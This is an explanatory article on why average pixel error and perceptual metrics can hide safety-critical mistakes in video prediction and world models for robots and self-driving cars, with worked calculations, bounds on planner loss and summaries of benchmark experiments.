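# When pixel-level prediction error misleads about the safety of learned models

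## What does pixel-level prediction error measure?

A video prediction model is a neural network that predicts the next frames of a video from the last few. Developers usually grade such a model by its pixel-level error, which is the difference between each predicted image and the one the camera recorded, averaged over all pixels. Robots and self-driving cars increasingly rely on these models to choose their actions. For them, a prediction's usefulness depends on a few quantities in the scene, such as the distance to a person on the road, and a low average error does not guarantee that those quantities are right.

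*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) opens with a pedestrian who appears from behind a white car, about to cross the street. An autonomous car must either brake hard or drive on. A video prediction model takes a sequence of context frames, each an array of width × height × colour values, and outputs the next few frames in the same format. The decision to brake depends on where the pedestrian is in the predicted frames.

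### What the models predict, and who relies on it

A video prediction model in the narrow sense only continues a film. A world model predicts what will happen next given an action, so the same street can have one future in which the car brakes and another in which it does not. Leaving aside a term for language instructions, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define it as a conditional probability:

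$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t,\ a_{t:t+H-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the scene at time $t$, $a$ is the sequence of actions, and $H$ is how many steps ahead the model predicts. The state can be the camera image itself, but in many world models it is a latent state, a compressed description of the scene that an encoder network computes from the image. Using latent states saves a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, cites a robot system called V-JEPA 2-AC that takes about 16 seconds to plan one action in latent space, while comparable planning with generated pixels takes about 4 minutes.

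Hou and colleagues hold that in robotics, prediction quality matters only as far as it helps with action. Wrong predictions can cause accidents in three uses in particular.

One is planning, in which a component called the planner compares candidate actions by their predicted results and picks one. For the car approaching the pedestrian, the candidates might be holding speed, easing off and braking hard. The world model predicts a short future for each action, and a scoring rule ranks the futures. The car carries out the first part of the action with the best future, then the cycle repeats with a new camera image. If the model omits the pedestrian from the future in which the car holds its speed, that future will probably get the best score.

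World models are also used to train policies. A policy is the rule a robot or vehicle uses to choose its actions, now usually a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many rounds of trial and error, which are expensive on real hardware and too dangerous around real pedestrians. Trials inside a world model require only computation, but if a policy can drive through predicted pedestrians without penalty, it will learn to do so and will keep that fault after training ends.

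The remaining use is testing before deployment. Engineers run a finished policy inside the model, score each imagined run and estimate how often the policy would succeed. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that real trials are laborious because a person has to reset the scene, watch the robot and record the result each time. If the model fails to predict a collision, a dangerous policy can pass the test.

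### From pixels to decibels

The most common pixel-level error is the mean squared error, or MSE. For $N$ pixel values $x_i$ in the real image and $\hat{x}_i$ in the predicted one,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 .$$

For a video, the sum runs over all pixels, colour channels and frames. Papers mostly report the same information on a logarithmic scale, as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

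$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the largest value a pixel can take. Lower MSE is better, and higher PSNR is better.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so that $L = 1$. One prediction gets three pixels right and misses the fourth by 0.2, so its MSE is 0.04 / 4 = 0.01 and its PSNR is 20 dB. Another misses all four pixels by 0.1, so its MSE is (4 × 0.01) / 4 = 0.01 and its PSNR is also 20 dB. A small error spread over the whole image can therefore get the same score as a larger error in one place.

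Published decibel figures are easier to interpret when converted back to pixel error. *OneWorld* (2026) reports 27.9 dB on BAIR, a standard collection of small videos of a robot arm pushing objects around. That corresponds to an MSE of about 0.0016, or a typical pixel error of 4 per cent of the brightness range. *UniWorld* (2026), which predicts videos of 720 frames, reports 13.4 dB with the first frame left out, a typical error of about 21 per cent. We can't rank the two models by these figures, because decibels are not comparable between tests as different as short clips of 64 × 64 pixels and half a minute of video.

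The order of averaging also affects the score. *UniWorld* computes a decibel value for each video and then averages those values. Suppose one video has an MSE of 0.001 (30 dB) and another has an MSE of 0.1 (10 dB). The average is 20 dB, but averaging the squared errors first gives an MSE of 0.0505, or about 13 dB. Averaging decibels therefore reduces the effect of a badly predicted video, which may be the one that shows a pedestrian.

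### Perceptual metrics and latent losses

Much of the criticism of MSE came from image processing and concerned how pictures look. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, distorted a photograph of Einstein in six ways while keeping the MSE nearly constant, between 306 and 313 for pixel values from 0 to 255. A uniform shift in brightness left the picture looking almost untouched, while blur and heavy compression badly degraded it. Perceptual metrics are meant to capture such differences, and three of them now appear in most papers on video prediction.

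SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average brightness, contrast and structure of two images, window by window. Identical images score 1. In the Einstein test, the brightness-shifted picture scores 0.987, the blurred one 0.641 and the compressed one 0.580.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and measures the distance between the network's internal activations. A lower value means the images are more alike. Zhang, Isola and colleagues calibrated it on human judgements in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). For each of the 484,000 judgements in their dataset, a person looked at a small image patch and two distorted copies, then picked the copy closer to the original.

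The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. In *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) feed both sets to a network trained to recognise human actions, fit a normal distribution to the network's outputs for each set, and compute the distance between the two distributions. FVD therefore does not compare each prediction with the recorded future of the same clip. A model that makes pedestrians step out about as often as they really do, but in the wrong clips, could still get a good FVD. FVD is also not very sensitive to errors in motion. In the experiments in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024), it rose only slightly when the order and movement of frames were heavily corrupted.

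Human ratings of video quality are also a doubtful guide to safety. In *Understanding the Perceived Quality of Video Predictions*, Somraj, Kashi and colleagues (2020) had 50 people rate 300 predicted videos from 0 to 100. MSE, SSIM and several network-based measures correlated poorly with the ratings. But the viewers gave nearly the same average rating to a video that grows steadily blurrier (40) and one in which a robot arm vanishes (41). For a planner that has to keep clear of the arm, its disappearance is surely the worse error, so a metric that agreed perfectly with these viewers would still rank the two videos wrongly.

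World models that use latent states can measure prediction error without comparing pixels. Their prediction loss is the difference between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the real next image. Mei and colleagues list two common forms, squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The scale of the loss depends on the encoder, so a loss of 0.02 in one model can't be compared with a loss of 0.05 in another.

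### Recordings, reactions and the gap to the pedestrian

Developers normally compute all these scores in open-loop evaluation, comparing predictions or plans with a recording that does not react to them. In closed-loop evaluation, they let the system act, either on a robot, on a test track or in a simulator, so each action changes what the cameras pick up next.

Suppose the recording shows a human driver braking in time for the pedestrian, and the policy under test brakes one second later. In the open loop, the next image still comes from the recording, in which the car has already slowed down, so the late reaction produces one second of wrong outputs but doesn't affect what the policy sees next. In the closed loop, a car travelling at 10 metres a second begins to brake 10 metres further on, and every later decision starts from that worse position.

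Wang and colleagues find an "open-loop bias" in current benchmarks for world models. Many tests start each prediction from real frames, which removes the model's earlier mistakes, whereas a simulator has to stay believable after a thousand steps on its own output. Some recent papers report both open-loop and closed-loop results. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) gives PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FVD for predicted videos alongside the share of tasks a robot completes in the closed loop, and the two kinds of result can conflict. Its test videos come from expert runs, so they probably contain few failures for the model to predict. Driving research also commonly uses an open-loop measure, displacement error, which is the distance between a predicted path and the recorded one.

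If the gap between the car and the pedestrian shrinks to zero while the car is moving, someone gets hurt. The texture of the asphalt and the shape of the clouds make no difference. The gap is a safety-relevant variable, meaning a quantity whose value decides whether harm occurs. For a kitchen robot, such a variable might be the temperature of a pan. Neither MSE nor any of the perceptual metrics has a term for the gap. It affects the score only through the pixels that change with it, and the score combines those with all the other pixels.

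Researchers can measure one chosen quantity directly. *GroundedDream* (2026), a study of world models for training robot policies, reports a position error alongside PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. A tracking program follows the target object separately in the generated and real videos, and the error is the distance between the two positions, averaged over 500 test runs. For a street scene, the same method would track the pedestrian in both videos and convert pixels into metres. Somebody would first have to choose the pedestrian as the object to track, and the tracker would have to work on predicted images, where the pedestrian may be blurred or missing.

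### Why averages became the standard

A pixel average needs none of this preparation. The target is the recorded frames that follow the input, so nobody has to label anything. The same few lines of code can be used to score predictions for a kitchen robot or a car. Wang and Bovik note that squared error takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel, has no parameters to set, and has mathematical properties that make it easy to minimise. They also attribute its use to habit, since older papers report MSE or PSNR and newer ones must do the same to be comparable. Closed-loop trials on real robots, by contrast, are slow and few. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* runs 15 per task and model, so a single trial changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points.

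Mean squared error (MSE) is convenient, but it assumes that every pixel is equally important, as Wang and Bovik point out. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who introduced the measure in its statistical form, remarked that it was arbitrary in relation to the actual loss in an application. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a paper on grading transmitted images, notes that a small error on a traffic light may matter much more than a larger one in a flat background, a difference that MSE does not measure. Averages are still the norm, though the survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that no single metric covers everything a world model has to get right.

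*Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) tested video prediction networks on short clips of human activities, in which most of the image stands still. Copying the last frame predicts the static pixels correctly. On whole images, this copy scored higher than the best trained network for the first predicted frame (30.0 dB against 29.6). Mathieu and colleagues called the whole-image comparison "not really meaningful" and based their main results on the moving areas, which they identified using optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between frames. In those areas, the best network scored 32.0 dB and the copy 28.6.

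Their correction removes the easiest pixels from the average, but motion is only a rough stand-in for importance. A swaying tree counts as much as a person stepping off the kerb. When the camera is on a moving car, nearly everything in view shifts from frame to frame, so the mask would leave almost the whole street in the score.

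## How can a low average error hide a dangerous mistake?

An average over pixels and clips weights each mistake by its share of the data. A person on the road takes up a tiny part of the image, and crashes are a tiny part of the recordings, so mistakes about either barely raise the average. Averages also mislead when several futures are possible, and when each recording shows the result of only one action. In the calculations below, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

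### A pedestrian covers a thousandth of the image

A 512-by-320 frame contains 163,840 pixels. A pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 pixels high covers 160 of them, about 0.1 per cent. An adult appears this size from about 38 metres away through a camera with a 60-degree field of view. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels that distance in less than three seconds.

Suppose the pedestrian's pixels differ from the road behind by 0.3. One model predicts the frame perfectly, except that it shows road where the pedestrian should be. Another model keeps the pedestrian but makes the whole frame brighter by 0.02, which should not change any driving decision. Their errors are

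$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{deleted}} = \frac{160 \times 0.3^2}{163{,}840} \approx 0.000088, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{brighter}} = 0.02^2 = 0.0004,$$

or 40.6 dB and 34.0 dB. The model that deletes the person scores better by more than 6 dB. The order reverses only if the pedestrian's contrast rises above 0.64. Averaging over time widens the gap: if the pedestrian is in view for 5 of a clip's 25 frames, the deletion scores more than 47 dB over the whole clip, while the brightness shift stays at 34.

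Developers often train the model on the same kind of average, so training does little to correct such a deletion. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that a controller ignores most of the image, and that capacity used on the background makes predictions worse in the few regions that determine the action. According to *TaskSense* (2026), models trained to reconstruct whole images do substantially worse at their tasks when the relevant objects take up only a small part of the image.

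In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested the effect of where an error falls while holding its total size fixed. In their gridworld, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, of which six matter for the task and six are distractors. The researchers added noise to the predictions of a perfect model. With noise only on the distractors, the agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of trials. With noise on the relevant numbers as well, the total error was within 1 per cent of the first model's, but the agent succeeded in only 37 per cent. Unlike a planner that works from images, the planner here reads only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the distractors was harmless by design.

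### Crashes are rare in the data

Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a crash, and a model's error on that clip is 100 times its usual error. Relative to the usual error, the mean is

$$\frac{9{,}999 \times 1 + 1 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 1.0099 .$$

The crash adds about 1 per cent to the average error. A rival model that predicts the crash as accurately as everything else, but is 1 per cent less accurate throughout, gets nearly the same score. Many test sets would not contain the crash, because 1,000 clips drawn at random have a 90 per cent chance of including none.

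A factor of 100 is also generous, because the frames where something important happens may look no worse than the rest. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, measured this with world models of Atari games. Each model predicted 60 steps of play from real starting frames and recorded actions. A separate detector read the points scored in the predicted frames, and the researchers compared the total with the real one. They then replaced some predicted frames with real ones and recalculated the total.

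Restoring the few steps around a scoring event or the end of a game removed a median of 70 per cent of the error in the total. Restoring the same number of random steps removed 17 per cent, and restoring the steps with the largest squared pixel error removed 15 per cent. Pixel error was therefore no better than chance at finding the frames that mattered. It was slightly lower at the events than elsewhere (median ratio 0.85). When a planner chose among eight plans, restoring the events also reduced its median shortfall relative to the best plan from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalised scale.

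In the game Freeway, a predictor trained on squared error reproduced only 9 per cent of the scoring events. Allowing for timing errors of up to eight steps raised this to 15 per cent, so most of the events were missing rather than late. A diffusion model, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise, reproduced 94 per cent. But Liu and Tang also trained the same diffusion network on squared error, and it reproduced 95 per cent. Training on squared error therefore doesn't always remove events, and the choice of network can matter more than the loss. Points in Atari are also far more common than crashes on a road, and nearly all the error came from missed points rather than missed game endings. The experiment is good evidence that pixel error fails to capture decisive moments, but it did not test events as rare as one in 10,000.

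A model can also predict an event badly because the event is rare in its training data, as happened in the gridworld of Wang and colleagues. They trained a network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. The squared error on the number that records whether the agent is carrying the key averaged only 0.07, but it was 0.67 at the moment of pickup. The model predicted 0.19 where the true value was 1, and the door opens only when this number is above 0.5. The model therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal, although the model's total error matched that of noisy models that succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

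### Squared error favours a ghost

Often the frames so far do not settle what happens next. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb will step out with probability $p = 0.1$. At a pixel that the pedestrian would cover, the real image then differs from the empty road by $c = 0.3$ with probability 0.1, and by nothing otherwise. A model that predicts a difference of $x$ has the expected squared error

$$E(x) = p\,(c - x)^2 + (1 - p)\,x^2 ,$$

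which is lowest at $x = pc = 0.03$. The best-scoring image contains a ghost at a tenth of the pedestrian's contrast, although in reality the person is either there or not. Mathieu and colleagues described the same effect for two equally likely futures, where the prediction with the least squared error is their average even if that average almost never occurs.

| Prediction | Expected squared error per pedestrian pixel |
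|---|---|
| Ghost at a tenth of the contrast | 0.0081 |
| Empty road | 0.0090 |
| Pedestrian in a random 10% of predictions, otherwise empty road | 0.0162 |
| Pedestrian every time | 0.0810 |

Predicting an empty road gives an error only 0.0009 higher on these pixels than predicting the ghost. The pixels make up 0.1 per cent of the frame, so leaving out the pedestrian adds less than one millionth to the frame's error. For a model with an error of 0.0004 elsewhere, the difference is about a hundredth of a decibel.

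The third row is more troubling. A model that generates sharp futures in the right proportions gives a planner what it needs to judge the risk, but its expected error on these pixels is 1.8 times that of a model that never shows the pedestrian. Switching to absolute error doesn't solve this because, as Mathieu and colleagues note, it leads the model to predict the median instead of the mean, and at a probability of 0.1 the median is an empty road.

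Models that predict features or latent states instead of pixels can have the same problem. Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, report that models which make a single prediction in the feature space of a pretrained vision network also merge several futures into one blurry mean. They instead sample different futures in that space. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes a robot manipulation model, retrained only on its latent states, in which a grasped object disappeared from the predictions while the robot was carrying it. The object was missing from about step 28 to step 40 and reappeared only in the basket.

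### A model can fit the recordings without learning what actions do

Suppose every driver in the recordings brakes when a pedestrian steps out. A model that ignores its action input and always predicts that the car will slow down is then right on every recorded clip of this situation. If a planner tests the action "hold speed", the model still predicts that the car will slow down and keep a safe gap.

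Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, express this in an equation. Let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the true probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the policy that produced the recordings. The transitions in the data then follow

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, da ,$$

which no longer depends on the action. Where the recorded policy nearly always does the same thing, a model can fit the data by learning $T^{\pi}$ in place of $T$.

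Nam and colleagues looked for this in models trained on expert behaviour, including in Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in states where the expert's goal left little choice of action, such as on the way to the block, and the same held in three other environments. A weak response does not prove that a prediction is wrong, but the models also performed poorly when the task changed from pushing the block to avoiding it. Models that received exact positions instead of images coped with the avoidance task, so part of the failure came from the image encoder.

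In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) trained models of soft objects under pushing forces, with and without the action as an input. Across four pairs of training runs, each kind of model had the lower ten-step error twice. Feeding in a wrong action changed the one-step error by at most 0.04 per cent. This was partly because many of the pushes were too weak to show up. In 41.5 per cent of the comparisons, the recorded push and the substituted one led to identical images. But the models also responded too weakly where the difference was clearly visible. The median predicted change, measured as squared distance in the latent state, was 0.5 per cent of the real change in one model and 2.2 per cent in another.

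Changing the training data can improve how well a model predicts the effects of actions without much changing its average prediction error. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, trained the same dynamics network on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations and, separately, on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two versions had similar errors in predicting the state, but the one trained with noise was about 16 per cent more accurate at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube, and about 48 per cent more accurate when inserting a peg. The test requires a simulator that can return to the same starting state, and the researchers leave open how much better action predictions improve planning.

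Models that do use the action can learn the wrong connection from it, because drivers may brake for hazards that the camera doesn't show. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 10 of 100 recordings, without any sign in the earlier frames. The driver, who saw more than the camera, brakes in all 10, and also in 9 of the other 90 for unrelated reasons. A pedestrian therefore steps out in 10 of the 19 recordings with braking and in none of the 81 without it. A model that fits these recordings perfectly will predict a clear road whenever the planned action is to hold speed, although the real chance of a pedestrian stepping out is still 10 per cent.

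Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that predictions learned from recordings match the effect of actually taking an action only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the earlier frames contain. Real driving recordings can't be used to check this directly, because each episode shows the outcome of only one action.

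### How much a planner can lose

How much a wrong prediction costs depends on the plans that a planner compares. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove an upper limit on that cost. For each candidate plan $u$, let $D(u)$ be its true cost and $\hat{D}(u)$ the cost the model predicts. The planner carries out $\hat{u}$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while the plan that is really best is $u^*$. Let $g$ be the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the candidates. Then

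$$D(\hat{u}) - D(u^*) \le 2g .$$

The proof has three steps:

$$D(\hat{u}) \;\le\; \hat{D}(\hat{u}) + g \;\le\; \hat{D}(u^*) + g \;\le\; D(u^*) + 2g .$$

The first step holds because the prediction for $\hat{u}$ is off by at most $g$. The second holds because the planner chose $\hat{u}$ for having the lowest predicted cost. The third holds because the prediction for $u^*$ is also off by at most $g$.

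The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a good plan has a penalty of 10 and a bad one has a penalty of 20, and the model predicts 15 for both. Each prediction is off by 5, but if the planner breaks the tie by choosing the bad plan, its penalty is 10 higher, twice the prediction error.

The theorem assumes that the planner finds the lowest predicted cost among its candidates. Real planners search by sampling, but the proof still holds if the search ends within some margin of the lowest predicted cost, with that margin added to the limit. You et al. define cost as the distance between the latent states of the plan's end and the goal. The proof would hold for any other definition of cost, but it protects only against harm that the cost includes. If the latent state leaves out a pedestrian, hitting them adds no cost in either $D$ or $\hat{D}$.

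Researchers disagree about whether to attribute a bad choice to the model or the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the failure rate that remains when a given model is used with the best possible planner for a given computing budget. If a planner searches situations the model was not trained on and returns a plan that the model scores too highly, the paper counts that as search error, because another planner could have avoided it. For a car about to set off, the distinction matters mainly for deciding what to repair.

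### Why average error sets no such limit

The gap $g$ is a maximum over the plans the planner considers, whereas validation error is an average over recorded data. You and colleagues relate the two through a lemma about where the model is used. Let $\delta_\mu^2$ be the mean squared error on the recorded data and $\delta_\nu^2$ the mean squared error on the states that the candidate plans reach. If the plans reach no kind of state more than $w$ times as often as it occurs in the data, then

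$$\delta_\nu^2 \le w\, \delta_\mu^2 .$$

If some plans lead to states that never occur in the data, no value of $w$ is large enough. A model can then have zero error on every recording and an arbitrarily large error on those plans, because the data don't constrain its predictions there. Planners reach such states easily because they try actions that no sensible driver would take.

The paper also concludes that the correlation between validation error and success tends to zero, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The lemma shows that a low error guarantees nothing outside the data. Low error and success could still be correlated in practice, for instance if networks that fit the recordings well also tend to extrapolate well. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

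Another lemma concerns the direction of the error. Following the proof of the theorem, but keeping the signs, gives

$$D(\hat{u}) - D(u^*) \;\le\; \big[\hat{D}(u^*) - D(u^*)\big] + \text{Hole} ,$$

where "Hole" is the largest amount by which the model underestimates any plan's cost. A hole is dangerous because a planner searches for low predicted costs and will tend to find it. Squared error, on the other hand, treats an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size alike.

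Overestimating the cost of the best plan can increase the loss, as the first term of You and colleagues' formula shows. Their conclusion that only underestimates affect the loss, and that overestimates merely make the planner conservative, is therefore too strong. Suppose an emergency swerve would cost 10 but the model predicts 30, and it correctly predicts 25 for braking. The planner brakes and loses 15, although the model underestimated nothing. Without underestimates, however, the chosen plan never turns out worse than predicted.

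### An example with two models

Suppose a planner can choose between a safe plan that costs 10 and a disastrous one that costs 100. The disastrous plan appears in 1 of 1,000 recorded steps. Model A predicts a cost of 1 for the disastrous plan, an error of 99, and predicts every other cost exactly. Model B overstates every cost by 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error on the recordings | 0.099 | 5 |
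| Mean squared error on the recordings | 9.8 | 25 |
| Predicted cost of the safe plan | 10 | 15 |
| Predicted cost of the disastrous plan | 1 | 105 |
| Plan chosen | disastrous | safe |
| Loss compared with the best plan | 90 | 0 |
| Largest loss the theorem allows | 198 | 10 |

Model A has the lower error on both averages, but it picks the disastrous plan every time. Model B's predictions are all wrong by the same amount, so it ranks the plans correctly. Squared error penalises Model A's mistake of 99 much more heavily than absolute error does, but Model A still scores better as long as the disastrous plan makes up less than about 1 in 390 steps.

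The example also fits the lemma on recorded data. A planner that always picks the disastrous plan uses it 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the recordings, so $w = 1{,}000$. Multiplying $w$ by Model A's mean squared error of 9.801 gives 9,801, which is $99^2$. If the recordings had never contained the plan, Model A's average error would have been zero.

### What the control experiments found

You et al. tested the theory with world models that plan in latent states. One task was Push-T, and the other was TwoRoom, in which an agent finds its way between rooms. They trained each model with either a one-step or a multi-step prediction loss, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured validation error on expert recordings and then let a planner act with the model. The planner drew 300 candidate action sequences, kept the best 50 and searched again around those.

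On Push-T, the three models with the one-step loss had validation errors of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Over all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was only 0.024. Success had a rank correlation of 0.62 with a score for how well each model's predictions matched reality on the states the planner reached. Within a single training run, the version with the lowest validation error succeeded 90 per cent of the time, while the version saved one epoch earlier succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

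The fourteen-point spread is weaker evidence than it looks. The three validation errors lie within 8 per cent of their middle, so the result shows only that validation error did not distinguish between models that were already close. It might still distinguish a good model from a poor one. Chance also contributes to the spread, since even with 100 test episodes, a success rate of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 3.6 points. You et al. acknowledge that one weak seed accounts for part of the Push-T result and that five seeds would be needed to establish it. They also found that choosing models by their score on planner-reached states did no better than choosing them by measured success.

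According to the paper, training on multi-step predictions should not help control, because it reduces errors only within the recorded data. On Push-T, however, models trained this way succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84.7 per cent for models trained with the one-step loss. The weak seed may explain the difference, and on TwoRoom the two losses gave almost the same success rate.

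Simulations with artificial systems supported the theory more clearly. The planner lost nothing when its actions stayed within the region covered by the data, or when the system was linear, because a linear model could then extrapolate correctly. When its actions went outside that region and the system was nonlinear, the average loss rose from 0.61 to 11.9 as the nonlinearity grew. The paper's calculated upper limits for those two cases were 20.5 and 564. The limits held, but they were more than 30 times the actual average losses, which is too high to be useful as estimates.

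### When a low average does limit the harm

The lemma on recorded data also shows that if the planner's candidates stay among states that the recordings cover well, $w$ is moderate and a low average error keeps the error on those plans low. A warehouse robot that repeats the same few movements may meet this condition. The recordings have to cover the bad plans as well as the good ones, because $w$ depends on the plan that the planner overuses most.

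For policies trained inside a world model, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a similar guarantee. Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is the total inside the model:

$$|J_{\hat{M}}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat{M}}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\pi}} .$$

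$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average error on the recorded data, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far the new policy departs from the recorded one in any state. If the new policy takes an action that the recorded one never took, $\epsilon_\pi$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds, however accurate the model is.

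Even when the new policy is identical to the old one, the guarantee is loose. With the common discount factor of 0.99, the first term is about $14{,}000\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}$, while no policy can collect more than $100\,R_{\max}$ in total. The first term is smaller than that maximum only if the average error is below about 0.00005. Wei and colleagues add that keeping a new policy close to the old one may defeat the purpose, since the usual aim is to improve on the old one quickly.

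Developers can instead make the planner start its search near the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) trains a model on short sequences of actions and matches the distribution of those sequences to the one from which the planner draws its first candidates. On these candidates, the model's error is at most its training error plus a term for any mismatch between the two distributions. This bound covers only one prediction step, and it no longer applies directly once the planner narrows its search towards the plans that look best. You et al. suggest adding a penalty to the predicted cost that grows with distance from the recorded data. A large enough penalty stops the planner from choosing bad plans because their predicted cost is wrongly low, but it also rules out good plans that nobody recorded.

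## Do better prediction scores mean better robot control?

The planner bound shows how much a planner can lose in the worst case. Models with better prediction scores might still lead to better robot control most of the time. Researchers have tested this by training many models, scoring their predictions and then letting a planner or policy act with each one. The relationship between prediction scores and control depends on the task and the metric, and on some tasks better scores go with worse control.

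### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an algorithm fits a model of its environment to recorded experience and then uses the model to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that these steps pursue different objectives. Training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded transitions as likely as possible, while the controller looks for the actions with the highest expected reward:

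$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i) .$$

The reward $r$ does not appear in the training objective. Lambert and colleagues called this "objective mismatch" and looked for its effects in two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in half-cheetah, a two-legged figure has to run. The models predicted positions and speeds, not images.

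The researchers gathered 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models and measured the average reward over ten trials with each. They compared this reward with each model's prediction score, which was the likelihood it gave to three kinds of data: expert runs, the learning algorithm's own attempts, and samples from across the whole state space. On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. This trend broke down as the data covered more of the state space, and on samples from the whole space there was no clear relationship in either task.

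Lambert and colleagues also produced the mismatch between likelihood and reward on purpose. They took a cartpole model with which the controller earned a reward of 176, and used an optimiser to adjust the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on the validation data rose slightly. Ordinary training does not search for such models, so this shows only that they exist close to good ones. But the reward also peaked and then fell during ordinary training on cartpole, while the validation error was still slowly improving.

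As a partial remedy, the researchers gave more weight to training errors near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to the path did worse because they could not handle small deviations from it. Wei and colleagues later reviewed 46 papers that propose remedies. The most common is to train the model to estimate future reward correctly, even if its predicted states are less accurate.

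### The same planner with different video models

In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) studied this question in models that predict images. Their benchmark, VP2, fixes the robot, the training data, the planner and the scoring rule, so that only the video model changes. It has 11 task categories and 310 task instances, each with a starting state and a goal image. In 100 of the instances, a simulated arm pushes an object across a table. In the other 210, it sits at a desk and presses buttons, opens a drawer or a sliding door, or pushes a block off the edge.

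The planner uses visual foresight, a version of the usual planning cycle that scores each plan against the goal image. At each step it samples 200 action sequences, or 800 for the drawer and the sliding door, and the video model predicts the next ten frames for each. The planner scores each sequence by squared pixel error, and for the desk tasks it adds the output of a classifier trained to recognise success. It then shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored well.

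Tian and colleagues judged whether the robot succeeded by the simulator's true state at the end of each trial. They also ran the planner with the simulator in place of the video model to see how much the scoring rule and planner limit the results.

To get models with different prediction scores, they trained two networks, FitVid and SVG′, with each of three losses: squared error alone, squared error plus LPIPS, and squared error plus LPIPS with ten times the weight. The table gives some of the results, with LPIPS and SSIM multiplied by 100. Lower is better for FVD and LPIPS, and higher is better for SSIM.

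| Task | Network and loss | FVD | LPIPS | SSIM | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push objects | FitVid, MSE + LPIPS | 18.0 | 2.8 | 89.3 | 67% |
| Push objects | SVG′, MSE | 51.7 | 5.1 | 82.7 | 80% |
| Red button | FitVid, MSE | 9.0 | 0.62 | 97.4 | 58% |
| Red button | FitVid, MSE + LPIPS | 5.9 | 0.63 | 97.5 | 82% |
| Red button | FitVid, MSE + 10 × LPIPS | 6.8 | 0.70 | 97.3 | 32% |
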